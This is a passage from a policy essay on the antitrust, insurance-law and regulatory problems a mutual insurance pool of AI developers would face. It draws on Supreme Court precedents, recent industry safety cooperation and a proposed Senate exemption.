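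A safety purpose doesn't necessarily protect an agreement to limit competition from antitrust law. The engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a court applying the rule of reason can't excuse an agreement by finding that competition itself is harmful. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to delay their models by saying that racing is dangerous. An agreement to limit how capable models may become could face the same objection, unless Congress or a regulator imposed the limit.

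Other cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. Rivals can warn each other about a new way to defeat safeguards without depriving customers of anything. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and if the partners have notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. A 2004 law gives similar protection to organisations that write standards, though not to the companies taking part.

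Standards become more suspect when they keep newcomers out. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body liable because its volunteers, including an executive at a competing manufacturer, had used its letterhead to suggest that a new company's boiler safety device was dangerous.

The founders of an AI pool would face similar temptations. They could base the rules on their own methods, or require precautions that cost $50 million from a start-up with $40 million in revenue. They could justify this by saying, correctly, that a small company can cause a large disaster. But the pool would be easier to defend if it published its standards, scaled the required cover to each developer's activity and had appeals decided by people who didn't work for any of its members.

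The pool might hope to avoid these questions because it is an insurer. But the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which shields insurers from much of antitrust law, protects only the "business of insurance" where states regulate it, and an insurer can do many things that don't qualify. In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court considered three questions:

- Does the practice spread policyholders' risk?
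- Is it an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and its policyholders?
- Does it involve only companies in the insurance industry?

The case is an awkward precedent for a mutual whose members compete. The insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable, and the Court held that this peer review was not exempt from antitrust law. An AI pool's formula for sharing losses would probably be exempt. Inspections by competitors' engineers might not be, and a rule about when members may release models would be even less likely to be. Losing the exemption wouldn't make these practices illegal, but the pool would have to defend them under the ordinary rules.

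The developers have already started to cooperate without special antitrust protection. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Lehane compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines. The comparison is reasonable for incident reports and technical standards, but airlines would face antitrust trouble if they agreed to delay buying better aircraft.

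Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption anyway. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. According to Claims Journal, lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, but in September Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI measure before the end of the year. The exemption would help a pool circulate warnings, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to delay models. A pool that wanted that power would need a broader law.

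White House encouragement does not exempt AI developers from antitrust law. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their plan to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Working with auditors is unlikely to harm competition, but if an official asked developers to slow down together, that request would not give them immunity.

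### Would a pool displace public regulation?

A working pool could also give lawmakers a reason to leave AI safety to the industry. This happened on a small scale when the NRC cut its inspections of nuclear plants' management because INPO was doing similar work. An AI mutual would be a riskier substitute because its members would pay the inspectors and elect the board, and its losses would stop at $2 billion even if the public's losses were larger.

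Developers already try to shape the rules that bind them. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. He thought it contained good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to critics by pointing to sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Both accounts can be true, since a company may support some regulation and still prefer a version that leaves it more freedom. A mutual would give several such companies a joint voice.

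Supporters can answer that, as Trout notes, insurers sometimes ask for stricter regulation because it reduces the claims they pay. That is more plausible for an independent insurer than for one whose owners would have to obey the new rules. Supporters can also argue that there may be little federal regulation for a pool to displace. In September President Trump dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as "a hoax". A pool could at least impose some conditions while Congress did nothing.

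A law requiring developers to join a pool could limit the danger by keeping public powers separate. Regulators could set minimum standards, carry out their own inspections and require the pool to report serious breaches. Developers may tell the pool's inspectors less, though, if they expect a regulator to read the results. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential but makes sure the NRC learns about unreported breaches of federal rules. An AI pool could copy that compromise, but it would need a regulator able to act on the breaches it learned about.
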